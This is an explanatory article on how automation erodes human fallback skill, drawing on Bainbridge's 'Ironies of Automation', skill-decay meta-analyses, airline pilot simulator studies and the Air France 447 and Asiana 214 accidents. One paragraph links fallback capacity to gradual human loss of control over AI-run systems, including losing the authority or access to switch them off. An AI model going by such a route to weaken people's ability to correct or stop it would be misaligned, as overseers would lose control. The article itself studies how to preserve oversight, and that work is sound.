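# Measuring the loss of human fallback capacity under automation

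## What human fallback capacity is and how automation can reduce it

Human fallback capacity is the ability of the people actually available, when an automated system stops working, to do the task or catch errors in it, in time and to a stated standard. Pilots, reactor operators, doctors and programmers work with machines that do part of their job, and the plan is often for a person to take over if the machine fails. Psychologists who study work with machines have long worried about whether the person still can. People who seldom do a job tend to get worse at it, and a machine that does the job well gives them few chances to practise.

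In August 2023, staff at NATS, the company that runs British air traffic control, had to process flight plans by hand after an automatic system failed. Airlines file these plans before departure to set out their routes. On a public holiday, the system received a plan that involved two waypoints with the same three-letter code. The Independent reported that the system and its backup both shut down within 20 seconds, after more than 15 million plans without this situation arising. Staff then processed 60 plans an hour, compared with the usual 700 to 800 in a busy period. According to an official report that Aviation News summarised, the centre had seven terminals for manual entry, but nobody had trained the staff to enter full flight plans on them. The engineer who had to restart the system was off site and took an hour and a half to arrive.

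Training alone would probably not have closed that gap. Sixty plans an hour across seven terminals is one plan every seven minutes at each terminal, and matching the automated system would have required one every half minute. Fallback capacity therefore also depends on the number of people and terminals, and on how soon help arrives. Whether that capacity is judged sufficient depends on the standard used. NATS maintained that the airspace stayed safe throughout, so the fallback worked by that standard, but it failed badly at keeping flights moving.

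### Bainbridge's argument

Forty years earlier, Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why automation tends to leave people in this position. The paper is mainly about process plants, where operators steer a physical process towards target values, but it also includes some examples from the flight deck.

The argument starts with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be a fairly arbitrary collection. These tasks are checking that the automatic system works properly and, when it does not, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

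Taking over requires manual skill. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level in a few actions, while inexperienced operators make the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the fine sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent a long time watching a machine may take over with a beginner's skill. If the output starts to swing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was misjudged, and has to spend effort undoing misjudged corrections.

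Diagnosis requires knowledge of the process. Bainbridge warns that people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom use it. She adds that they learn about the process by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching without practical exercises will not supply much of this knowledge.

Operators have to take over when something has probably gone wrong, so the process needs unusual actions and the operator needs more skill than average. Operators used to get practice for these moments from routine work, but automation removes that work and leaves them with the hard cases.

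Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Studies of vigilance show that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. If a computer makes decisions faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can at most judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and the designer may have introduced the computer precisely because human judgement was not good enough.

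Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Bainbridge recommends a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, where that is impossible, practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training people.

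Bainbridge argues that automation erodes operators' skill but does not measure how much or how quickly. The effect should vary considerably between workplaces. Where alarms go off all day, operators get plenty of practice during normal work. Automation can also help in an emergency. In one study Bainbridge cites, pilots using the autopilot reported planning more during aircraft emergencies, perhaps because it left them free to think, but less in bad environmental conditions. Some operators seem to have felt the problem themselves. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching the process to manual.

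### Four ways a takeover can fail

Bainbridge's operator has several troubles at once, and they call for different remedies.

*Skill atrophy*, or deskilling, is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because automation did the work during training. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for medical trainees and adds "mis-skilling", in which the learner acquires a flawed skill that looks like real learning. The NATS staff look closer to never-skilling than to atrophy, at least in entering full plans, because they had not been trained to do that.

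The *out-of-the-loop problem* can strike someone whose skill is intact. People who have not been following a situation do not know what has just happened or what is about to. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over from a machine at once gets no such half hour. (Some researchers use the term for lost skill as well, but a briefing cures one and not the other, so it helps to keep them apart.)

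*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss problems it fails to flag. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experimental work, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) report that it occurs in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions prevented it. Automation bias causes errors while the aid is still running, so it matters more when the aid fails silently than when it shuts down and stops giving advice.

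All four causes can produce the same bad outcome, so an accident report of a botched takeover may not show which one was responsible. Separating them requires tests that change one condition at a time. The table gives the pattern to expect when each cause acts alone.

| Cause | Aid off, full briefing first | Aid off, sudden handover | Aid on, with a wrong answer planted | Retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
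| Skill atrophy | Worse than the person's own earlier score | Poor | Misses the error, and would miss it with the aid off | Faster than a beginner |
| Never-skilling | Poor, with no better score in the past | Poor | Misses the error, and would miss it with the aid off | About as slow as a beginner |
| Out-of-the-loop problem | Normal | Poor, then better as the person catches up | Catches the error if well briefed | Little effect |
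| Automation bias | Normal | Normal | Misses an error that the same person catches with the aid off | Little effect |

Atrophy is hard to tell apart from never-skilling unless somebody recorded a score before the automation arrived. Without that score, the speed of relearning is a clue. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), a doctoral dissertation, describes early twentieth-century experiments in which psychologists taught themselves typewriting or juggling, stopped, and tried again much later. One returned to the typewriter after 25 years, and again after 50, when he was over 80. In these studies people usually performed worse than when they had stopped, but they relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it.

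Real cases will mix these causes. An operator who has watched a screen for five years may be both out of practice and unaware of what the plant is doing that morning. A briefing would help only with the second problem.

### How fast unused skills fade

The best-known attempt to put numbers on atrophy is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that Arthur and colleagues published in 1998. By Tatel's account they gathered 189 data points from 53 articles, each comparing performance before and after a period in which people did not use or practise the skill. They expressed the change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. A loss of one standard deviation takes someone from the middle of the group to about the 16th percentile of where the group stood at the end of training. Tatel reproduces the results for 178 of the data points:

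| Time without use | Data points | Average change (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

The losses in the table grow much less steadily than people often suggest when they cite this study for a steady decline from almost nothing to well over one standard deviation after a year. (Tatel's text gives the end points as −0.01 and −1.40, slightly different from the table.) The loss within a week is about as large as the loss after six months to a year. The figure for more than a year, which matters most for a job a machine has taken over, comes from three data points.

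The disorder probably arises because studies with different gaps also used different tasks. Some had people memorise nonsense syllables, which they presumably forgot within days. When Tatel repeated the analysis on studies from the same era, keeping only skills with a substantial physical component, the loss of accuracy was 0.13 standard deviations within a week, 1.12 after six months to a year and 2.51 beyond a year. That looks more like a decline over time, although the last figure comes from only seven data points.

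Arthur and colleagues found that accuracy declined much more than speed, falling by 1.02 standard deviations on average compared with 0.33. Performance declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and only slightly more on laboratory tasks than on natural ones (0.98 against 0.93). The greater decline on cognitive tasks is worrying for fallback because diagnosing a fault or spotting an error in someone else's work is mostly cognitive. Experiments on airline pilots suggest the same pattern.

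Tatel's own analysis is much larger, with 457 sources, but covers only skills with a physical component. It estimates that accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people who stop using a skill lose half the accuracy they gained from training after about six and a half months, and half the speed after about 13 months. Occasional chances to perform the skill slowed the loss of accuracy. People tended to retain skill at more complex tasks better than at simple ones, possibly because they put more effort into learning them.

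The dissertation's rates may not apply directly to a real workforce. Time without use explained only about 14 percent of the variation in accuracy results between studies, so the number of months since someone last practised is a weak guide to how much skill that person has lost. The averages may also understate the loss, because many studies reported one score for a whole block of attempts, during which people were already relearning. The first attempt is likely to be the worst, and someone who takes over a failing system may not get another.

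Evidence from the professions where fallback matters most is limited and comes mostly from medicine. In *Competence retention in safety-critical professions*, Vlasblom and colleagues (2020) found 40 studies published since 2010 that met their criteria, 39 in medicine and one in aviation. Most showed that competence declined over time, and retention depended on the quality of the initial training, practice or refreshers, personal factors and the complexity of the task. In the 23 articles with enough data to plot a retention curve, novices who did not practise after their initial training lost the skill faster than novices who did, and faster than people with mixed or little experience. This fits the idea that people who learn a job shortly before it is automated are the most at risk of losing the skill, but none of these studies directly measured the effect of automation. Operators who watch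 a machine do their old job still see the work being done, which may or may not slow the loss.

### Why results with the aid on can hide the loss

An organisation usually can't detect a decline in human fallback capacity from its ordinary performance figures, because those figures measure the person and the machine together.

Suppose an automatic checker catches 95 percent of errors, and a human reviewer catches 80 percent of those it misses. Together they catch 99 percent. If the reviewer's skill declines until they catch only 20 percent of what the checker misses, the combined rate falls to 96 percent, a drop few managers would find alarming. If the checker meanwhile improves from 95 to 99 percent, the combined rate rises slightly, to 99.2 percent, even though the reviewer has lost three quarters of their original ability. If the checker then stops working, the organisation catches only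 one error in five, assuming the reviewer does equally well on all errors.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reaches a similar result with an economic model in which an organisation chooses how much practice to pay for. In its illustration, an organisation with a very informative checker finds 99.3 percent of errors on ordinary days, while one with a weaker checker finds 86.8 percent. When the checker first fails, the organisation with the better checker finds only 21.5 percent, while the other finds 75.0 percent. (These numbers are invented.) The better checker makes extra human skill less valuable on ordinary days, so the organisation stops paying for routine practice.

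The decision-makers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because practice costs money. The percentages depend on inputs that Gan and Gan chose, so they are not estimates for any actual firm. Gan and Gan also assume that skill and the checker largely substitute for each other. Some tools instead make expert interpretation more valuable, which could give decision-makers an incentive to maintain skill. In either case, measuring unaided performance requires testing people with the aid switched off.

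Gan and Gan also define future capacity as what remains of current capacity plus what is added by practice and training that have newly taken effect. Capacity declines when people do not use it, and automation reduces the practice that used to restore it through routine work. Training can replace that practice, but only once it has taken effect, so a course that begins on the day of a failure comes too late to help that day. Simulations or designed exercises may work as well as the old routine tasks, but confirming this requires testing what people can do afterwards, because hours of attendance do not show it.

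This accounting treats fallback capacity as a *state variable*, a quantity that describes a system's present condition, carries over from one period to the next and affects what can happen later. The water in a reservoir is a state variable, unlike the day's rainfall, which only adds to it. A manager can put more people on tomorrow's shift, but their skill will depend mostly on the work they have done over the past few years.

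The same property connects fallback capacity to *gradual loss of control*, a slow decline in people's ability to direct or correct AI-run systems, with no single event marking it. If people hand over routine work bit by bit, each step may improve ordinary results while their ability to step in shrinks. Fallback capacity is only one part of control, though. People could keep all their skills and still lose control of a system because they lack the authority to overrule it or the access to switch it off.

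## Airline pilots tested without their automation

Airline pilots are a convenient group for measuring unaided performance. A good simulator reproduces the cockpit, the motion and the weather, so a researcher can remove the automation without endangering anyone. Pilots also visit simulators regularly for training and checks.

Three systems do much of the flying that pilots once did by hand. The autopilot moves the controls, the autothrottle sets the engine power, and the flight director shows on a display which way to steer. A pilot can turn off the autopilot but leave the flight director on and follow its commands. Flying on "raw data" means turning off the flight director as well and working from the basic instruments. Both count as manual flight operations, so two studies of "manual flying" may have tested different skills.

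### Students who stopped for four months

Later researchers often start from an experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after about four months without practice. The experiment had nothing to do with automation. They reported the work in 1960 and published it in a journal in 1971 as *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills*.

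The subjects were 26 undergraduates at the University of Illinois, according to Gardlin and Sitterley (1972) in *Degradation of Learned Skills*, a review that Boeing prepared for NASA. They had four hours of classroom teaching and then either five or ten 50-minute sessions in a Link trainer, an early flight simulator. At least one later account calls them pilots.

The students forgot a fair amount of procedure, such as which step comes next. After the break, the share of possible errors that they made rose by 16.5 percentage points in the group that had trained for ten sessions and by 20.1 points in the group that had trained for five. They retained their steering skills better than their knowledge of procedure. The ten-session group became significantly worse only at holding airspeed, while the five-session group also lost some control of altitude and bank. Both groups steered as well as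 before within two to four sessions.

Gardlin and Sitterley think that skills last when they are well organised, and that steering tasks tend to be better organised in space and time than lists of steps. They doubt that there are really two kinds of skill, as in the usual summary that hand-eye skills last and cognitive skills fade. The experiment may support their explanation, because the students lost 10 or 11 percent on procedures they carried out while controlling the aircraft and 21 to 28 percent on those they carried out without having to fly. Flying may have reminded the students what came next.

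Unlike these students, professional pilots have practised for thousands of hours instead of a few, and they have not stopped flying. They sit in the cockpit while the automation controls the plane, and they are supposed to monitor it.

### Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether working pilots show the same pattern. Their subjects were 16 volunteers, seven captains and nine first officers, who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US carriers. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, including 623 in the past year. Each spent about five hours in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center, mostly flying around Memphis, whose airport few of them knew. A second pilot, working with the experimenters, carried out any task the subject delegated but offered no advice and pointed out no problems.

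To test hand flying, the experimenters had each pilot follow a programmed route in up to three conditions:

- with the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle all on;
- by hand, with the flight director and autothrottle on;
- by hand on raw data, with the autopilot and flight director off.

The pilots flew an arrival in all three conditions. In the two hand-flown conditions, they also flew an approach to the runway and a missed approach, in which the pilot gives up the landing and climbs away. The experimenters counted a deviation when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the needle showing the course reached the end of its scale.

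By that standard the pilots flew well. On the arrival they left the assigned course once in 96 hand-flown attempts. They missed an assigned speed in 8 percent of attempts on autopilot, 23 percent by hand with the flight director and 15 percent on raw data. These differences were not statistically significant, but with so few pilots, a real difference of that size could easily go undetected. The pilots had the most trouble with speed during the missed approach, where they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with the autopilot and flight director both off, so the group had kept most of this skill with very little deliberate practice.

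The pilots did much worse at navigation. On a modern airliner, the crew enter the whole route into a flight management computer before departure, and the computer then tracks the aircraft's position and steers from one waypoint to the next. The experimenters had the pilots navigate without it, using VOR, an older system in which the pilot has to tune in to radio beacons and follow them at each stage. All 16 had learned VOR navigation in their early training, but none still practised it without the computer.

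| Task without the flight management computer | Significant errors |
| --- | --- |
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Reach and hold assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Hold assigned speeds | 0 of 32 (0%) |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Identify the missed approach point | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 (19%) |
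| Fly the missed approach heading | 6 of 16 (38%) |

The missed approach point is the place where a pilot who still cannot see the runway has to give up the landing. Some pilots flew miles to one side of it, and others announced it three or more nautical miles too early or too late. Only one of the 16 pilots completed the exercise without making any of the errors in the table.

The pilots still remembered how to work the old radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next. Four pilots read a lower altitude off the chart and said it aloud but never started the descent. Their altitude errors averaged 4,686 feet.

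These pilots had practised their hand skills more than their thinking skills. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, which keeps some of the movements fresh, but none practised navigating without the computer. Some of the gap in how well the two kinds of skill held up may therefore come from unequal practice rather than from thinking skills being more prone to decay.

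### Instruments that failed without warning

Casner and colleagues also gave each pilot three instrument failures, after secretly disabling the system that normally announces them. First, the altimeter on the pilot's side lagged behind the true altitude. Then the heading indicator on that side showed a false direction. In both cases, other instruments in the cockpit still worked. Finally, the experimenters blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so every airspeed reading was wrong.

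Almost all the pilots noticed something odd and said so, but 12 of the 16 still followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. Those 12 included all five pilots who had not visibly checked the other altimeters and seven of the 11 who had. Six pilots followed the faulty heading indicator away from their assigned heading.

With the false airspeed, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column when the wings are close to losing lift. Fourteen lowered the nose in response to the first warning, but only five added power. Half the pilots solved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the others had between four and 13.

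The airspeed result is alarming but hard to interpret as a measure of lost skill. Fifteen pilots eventually diagnosed the fault, and nobody knows how many warnings a group of pilots from the 1960s would have set off in their place. Several causes from the previous section may also have contributed. A pilot who relied on the alerting system may have been slow to believe that it had missed something, which would be automation bias. Automation bias explains the altimeter failure less well, because the pilots who went off altitude ignored the flight director, an automated aid, and trusted a basic instrument that was wrong.

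Seven of the pilots said that they at least sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training. They did no better than the other pilots on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures and that this does not prepare pilots for others. Bainbridge raised the same difficulty about faults that nobody has thought to simulate.

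### Where the pilots' thoughts were

About every two minutes, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else about the flight (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated to the flight. Unrelated thoughts made up 20.0 percent of answers with the autopilot on, 11.7 percent when the pilots flew by hand with the flight director, and 6.9 percent when they flew on raw data. In the navigation tests, the share was 20 percent with the flight management computer and 5 percent without it.

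Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56), and mind wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in those errors. Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts over the whole session also set off more stall warnings when the airspeed indication failed (correlation 0.76). Mind wandering was not significantly correlated with errors in hand flying.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow along while the computer navigates keep their skills, and that pilots who let their attention drift lose them. If so, automation would be less of a threat, because its effect would depend on how people use the time it frees. The idea is reasonable, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. With 16 pilots, a measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The result for stall warnings depends heavily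 on the few pilots who had ten or more warnings. The direction of cause is also unclear. Pilots whose attention drifts in the simulator may make mistakes because they are distracted that day, even if they have lost no skill over the years. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to get pilots to monitor more actively for several months and then test whether their navigation improved.

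### Finer measurements of hand flying

Other researchers, who measured small differences in hand flying, found more erosion. Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots at a British low-fare airline for a doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, whose main results appeared in a journal in 2010. The pilots had just passed their annual proficiency check and stayed in the simulator for another half hour.

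Ebbatson made the task hard on purpose. The pilots flew in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. They had to follow the instrument landing system, a pair of radio beams that mark the line of the runway (the localizer) and the descent path towards it (the glide slope). At the bottom of the approach the runway was still hidden in cloud, so they had to climb away on one engine.

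An examiner judged that 78 percent of the pilots flew to the standard the airline wanted. The examiner rated the other 22 percent tolerable but weak, defined on the scale as not necessarily dangerous but no example to others. A second examiner, who independently rated 16 of the flights, nearly always agreed.

Ebbatson then compared the recordings with the pilots' experience. Total flying hours had no significant relationship with any measure of performance. Hours on older, less automated airliners were associated with smoother use of the controls in places, but not with a more accurate flight path. Recent practice mattered more. The pilots had flown an average of three approaches by hand in the past month, ranging from none to ten, and those who had flown more held a steadier airspeed on the approach. The correlation was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation.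 Airspeed control also declined among the Illinois students, even after ten sessions of training.

Ebbatson lists 74 measures of performance across the three parts of the flight, so about four correlations should have looked significant by chance alone. Twelve did, and in all of them the pilots with more recent practice performed better. That is probably not luck, though the number of comparisons makes any one correlation less certain. It's harder to rule out that skill leads to practice. Pilots have some choice about when to switch off the autopilot, and those who fly well by hand may enjoy it and so do it more often.

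Ebbatson suggested repeating the work with long-haul pilots, who land much less often. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, reported a study of that kind with 126 pilots from one European airline. The airline's rostering department chose them at random, so keen hand-fliers had no chance to volunteer. The pilots flew into Munich in low cloud and gusty wind, and the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, later analysed the same flights and give the make-up of the four groups:

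| Group | Pilots | Average age | Years since flight school | Total flight hours | Landings in past 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30.1 | 5.8 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36.4 | 12.2 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43.0 | 18.1 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 49.8 | 24.4 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul was the strongest predictor of how closely the pilot kept to the beams, and the long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted performance better than total hours, hours on the type of aircraft or years since flight school. The two middle rows of the table help separate the effect of recent practice from those of age and time since training. The short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers and had left flight school six years before them,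 but they landed about seven times as often. If age or time since training explained the results, the captains should have performed worse than the first officers.

*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), an earlier paper by the same research group, reports the size of the gap. It covers 57 pilots, many of whom are probably also among the 126, and compares the two extremes, long-haul captains and short-haul first officers. The captains' typical deviation was about two and a half times as large as the first officers' on the localizer and more than twice as large on the glide slope. Expressed as a correlation, the effect was between 0.73 and 0.79, which is very large. It does not reflect practice alone, because comparing two extreme groups inflates the effect and the groups also differ in age and rank.

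Seven of the 27 captains (26 percent) went outside the limits for a pilot's licence at some point in the approach, compared with two of the 30 first officers (7 percent). Most of the captains flew acceptably, but their performance varied far more than the first officers', so knowing that a pilot flies long-haul is a fairly poor guide to whether that pilot would cope without automation.

Flying style could explain some of the difference. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar distinguished pilots who kept correcting their path from those who held a steady course slightly off the ideal line. On the glide slope, constant correction was the main pattern in 78 percent of short-haul cases and 57 percent of long-haul ones. Perhaps some long-haul pilots saw a small, stable error and left it alone. But the researchers had told everyone to fly as accurately as possible, so style is a less convincing explanation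 for the whole gap.

### Why one study found the skill intact and others found it eroded

The studies disagree largely because the researchers measured the skill differently. If a pilot's airspeed used to wander by three knots and now wanders by six, Ebbatson's measure would show that the pilot had become twice as unsteady. The 747 study would record nothing, because it counted only deviations of more than ten knots. It also counted pilots as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while the licensing limit in the Munich study was one dot, a mark partway along, so the same pilot could fail the Munich test and pass the 747 study's.

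The studies also made different comparisons. Casner and colleagues compared pilots flying by hand with the same pilots on autopilot. They had no comparison group with more recent practice, so their design could not have shown whether all 16 pilots had become somewhat worse over time. Their hand-flying test was also easier than landing on one engine in a crosswind, and a slight loss of skill tends to show when the pilot has little attention to spare. The pilots were volunteers, so the more confident ones may have been more likely to take part.

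The papers' conclusions are closer than their titles suggest. Casner and colleagues describe their pilots' hand flying as rusty and recommend more practice on raw data. The results are consistent if hand-flying skill erodes gradually and most pilots remain within the safety margin. The number of pilots outside the margin matters most for fallback capacity, but fine measurements are still useful because they can show the margin shrinking before anyone falls outside it.

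### What pilots believe about their own skill

*Diminishing Skills?* (2010), an AeroSafety World article by the airline captain Michael Gillen, gives a reason not to rely on pilots' own assessments of their skill, although asking pilots would be much cheaper than testing them. Gillen surveyed 30 pilots at US airlines and compared their answers with how they flew in the simulator during their regular training.

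The pilots flew five manoeuvres on raw data, without a briefing. A check pilot graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 meant the standard for an airline transport pilot certificate, which they all held, and 3 meant minor deviations that the pilot promptly corrected. The average grades were 3.20 for take-off, 3.07 for a missed approach, 3.03 for an engine failure during take-off and 2.97 for an instrument landing. The lowest average was 2.37 for holding, in which the aircraft circles a fixed point while it waits, and which airline pilots almost never fly on raw data. All five averages were significantly below 4.

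In the survey, all 30 pilots agreed, 53 percent of them strongly, that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an instrument landing and a missed approach on raw data alone. But 79 percent also agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined. In Ebbatson's sample, 77 percent thought that flying a highly automated aircraft had made their manual skills worse. Pilots seem to know that their skills have declined but misjudge by how much. Gillen reports that the surveyed pilots' answers did not match their grades, so an airline could not have used the survey to identify the pilots who needed help.

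Some of the shortfall may come from the lack of a briefing, since candidates for a certificate normally know what they will have to fly. But the lack of a briefing makes the test a better measure of fallback, because real failures also come without warning. A more serious weakness is that there are no earlier grades for these 30 pilots. They presumably met the standard when they qualified, but nobody knows by what margin, or how they would have done then on an unannounced test.

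### Automation or too few landings

None of the studies of airline pilots followed the same pilots from before they flew automated aircraft. The researchers infer a loss of skill by comparing different pilots at one time, or by comparing pilots with a standard. Ebbatson acknowledges this weakness and proposes testing pilots at intervals as they move from older aircraft to automated ones. He adds that such a study would be expensive and that many pilots would drop out.

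The 747 pilots all remembered plenty of early training in raw-data flying and beacon navigation, so atrophy is a better explanation for their performance than never having learned the skills. This explanation may not hold for younger pilots. More than half of the pilots in Gillen's study had either never flown an aircraft without electronic flight displays or not flown one in over ten years.

The comparison between long-haul and short-haul pilots also cannot isolate the effect of automation. Long-haul pilots rely on the autopilot for hours at a time, but they make far fewer landings too, so they would be short of practice even without it. They also fly a different aircraft. The long-haul pilots at Munich flew the Airbus A340, which weighs more than four times as much as the short-haul pilots' A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the researchers argue that the greater weight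 may even help in gusty wind. But because each group flew only one type, the data cannot separate the effect of the aircraft from the effect of practice.

Gillen's results don't settle whether landing less often makes pilots worse at manual flying. His 12 pilots of wide-body aircraft typically made two landings in a stretch of work where his 18 pilots of smaller aircraft made 12 to 15, but the two groups got similar grades. He thinks the wide-body pilots' greater experience of older aircraft offset the effect of making fewer landings. That is hard to reconcile with Ebbatson's finding that long-term manual experience had no measurable effect on accuracy. A simpler explanation is that 30 pilots and a five-point scale are not enough to detect a moderate difference.

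Ebbatson's own study comes closer to isolating the effect of automation, because his pilots all flew the same type of aircraft for the same short-haul airline and differed in how often they switched off the autopilot. But he adjusted for career flight hours and not for flights in the past month, which ranged from none to 60, so pilots who had flown more approaches by hand may simply have made more flights. A 1995 simulator study by Veillette compared the two kinds of cockpit directly. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues report that pilots accustomed to automation strayed significantly further from the ideal path than pilots who were not, but the two groups were again different people.

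The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the cause is autopilot use, pilots can switch it off more often on the flights they already make. If the cause is too few landings, a long-haul pilot who flies every approach by hand will still get only about three a month. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest extra manual-skills training, or letting crews alternate between long-haul and short-haul flying.

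## How aviation regulators have tried to track manual flying

A simulator experiment tests a few dozen pilots, usually once. To find out whether fallback capacity is declining across the profession, a regulator needs a measure that covers most pilots and can be repeated every year. Aviation authorities have accident reports, licensing records and the data that airliners record on every flight. None of these sources was designed to measure hand flying, and so far they have given only a rough idea of how much pilots fly by hand and how well.

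### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, concluded in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot and autothrottle disconnected, and the co-pilot in the right-hand seat took the controls.

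He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. Within a minute it was outside the limits of safe flight. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later.

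In the original fault, the left-hand display showed a wrong speed for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for 61 seconds at most. The airline had an emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither co-pilot called for it.

The co-pilots had probably never had much of the skill they needed, so never-skilling is a better description than atrophy for this part of the job. Both had practised with unreliable airspeed in a simulator in the previous six months, but not at high altitude. They had met stall warnings only in basic training and in one or two early simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet, where they knew the warning was coming. At cruising altitude, the margin between normal flight and a stall warning is much smaller. Routine flights gave them no practice at flying by hand at that altitude either, because airline pilots leave the autopilot on in cruise.

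Other causes probably contributed. The captain had missed the events that led to the stall, a severe form of the out-of-the-loop problem. The flight director's steering bars repeatedly disappeared and reappeared, and BEA thinks they may have convinced the crew that their actions were right, which would be automation bias. Investigators cannot rerun the flight with one of these causes removed, so they cannot tell how much each one mattered.

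### Asiana 214

Four years later, on 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died, according to FlightGlobal. The runway's glide slope beam was out of service that day, but AOPA, a US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that investigators did not think this should have been a problem, because the crew could see the runway clearly.

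The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the crew had mismanaged the descent and that the pilot had accidentally switched off the automatic speed control. The crew then monitored the airspeed poorly and gave up the landing too late. AIN's *Asiana 214*, a trade-press account of the investigation, reports that a low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact and that the instructor in the right-hand seat pushed the throttles forward four seconds later.

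In slides on the accident, NTSB staff said the airline used as much automation as possible and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The pilot had never made a visual approach without a glide slope outside a simulator and felt stressed about it. The staff called him experienced but lacking in "critical flying skills". They also noted his instructor's simulator training had been very structured and the instructor had not intervened in time.

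The Air France crew knew that the autopilot had disconnected but could not fly the aircraft without it. The Asiana crew did not notice that the autothrottle was not controlling their speed. More hand-flying practice might have helped both crews, but the Asiana crew also needed to understand the autothrottle better. The NTSB blamed Boeing's documentation for part of their confusion about it.

### Why accidents are a poor gauge

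Lost skill usually causes an accident only when the automation stops working or misleads the crew, and the crew then fails to cope. Both events are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the automation causes a dangerous problem once in 100,000 flights, and that crews mishandle one such problem in 100. That would mean one accident in ten million flights. An airline that makes 350,000 flights a year, as Air France did by BEA's count, would have one about every 29 years.

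If that airline's pilots became twice as likely to fail, the interval would shrink to about 14 years, and it would take many decades of records to distinguish the change from bad luck. If engineers meanwhile halved the frequency of dangerous problems, the accident rate would not change.

Accident counts can miss evidence that crews are failing to take over from automation, as they did before the Air France crash. BEA examined earlier cases in which airliners of the same family lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and they tended to dismiss stall warnings as false. But none of the aircraft had strayed far from the intended path, so the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the risk under control and concentrated on replacing the probes. The first aircraft received its new probes two days before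 the crash.

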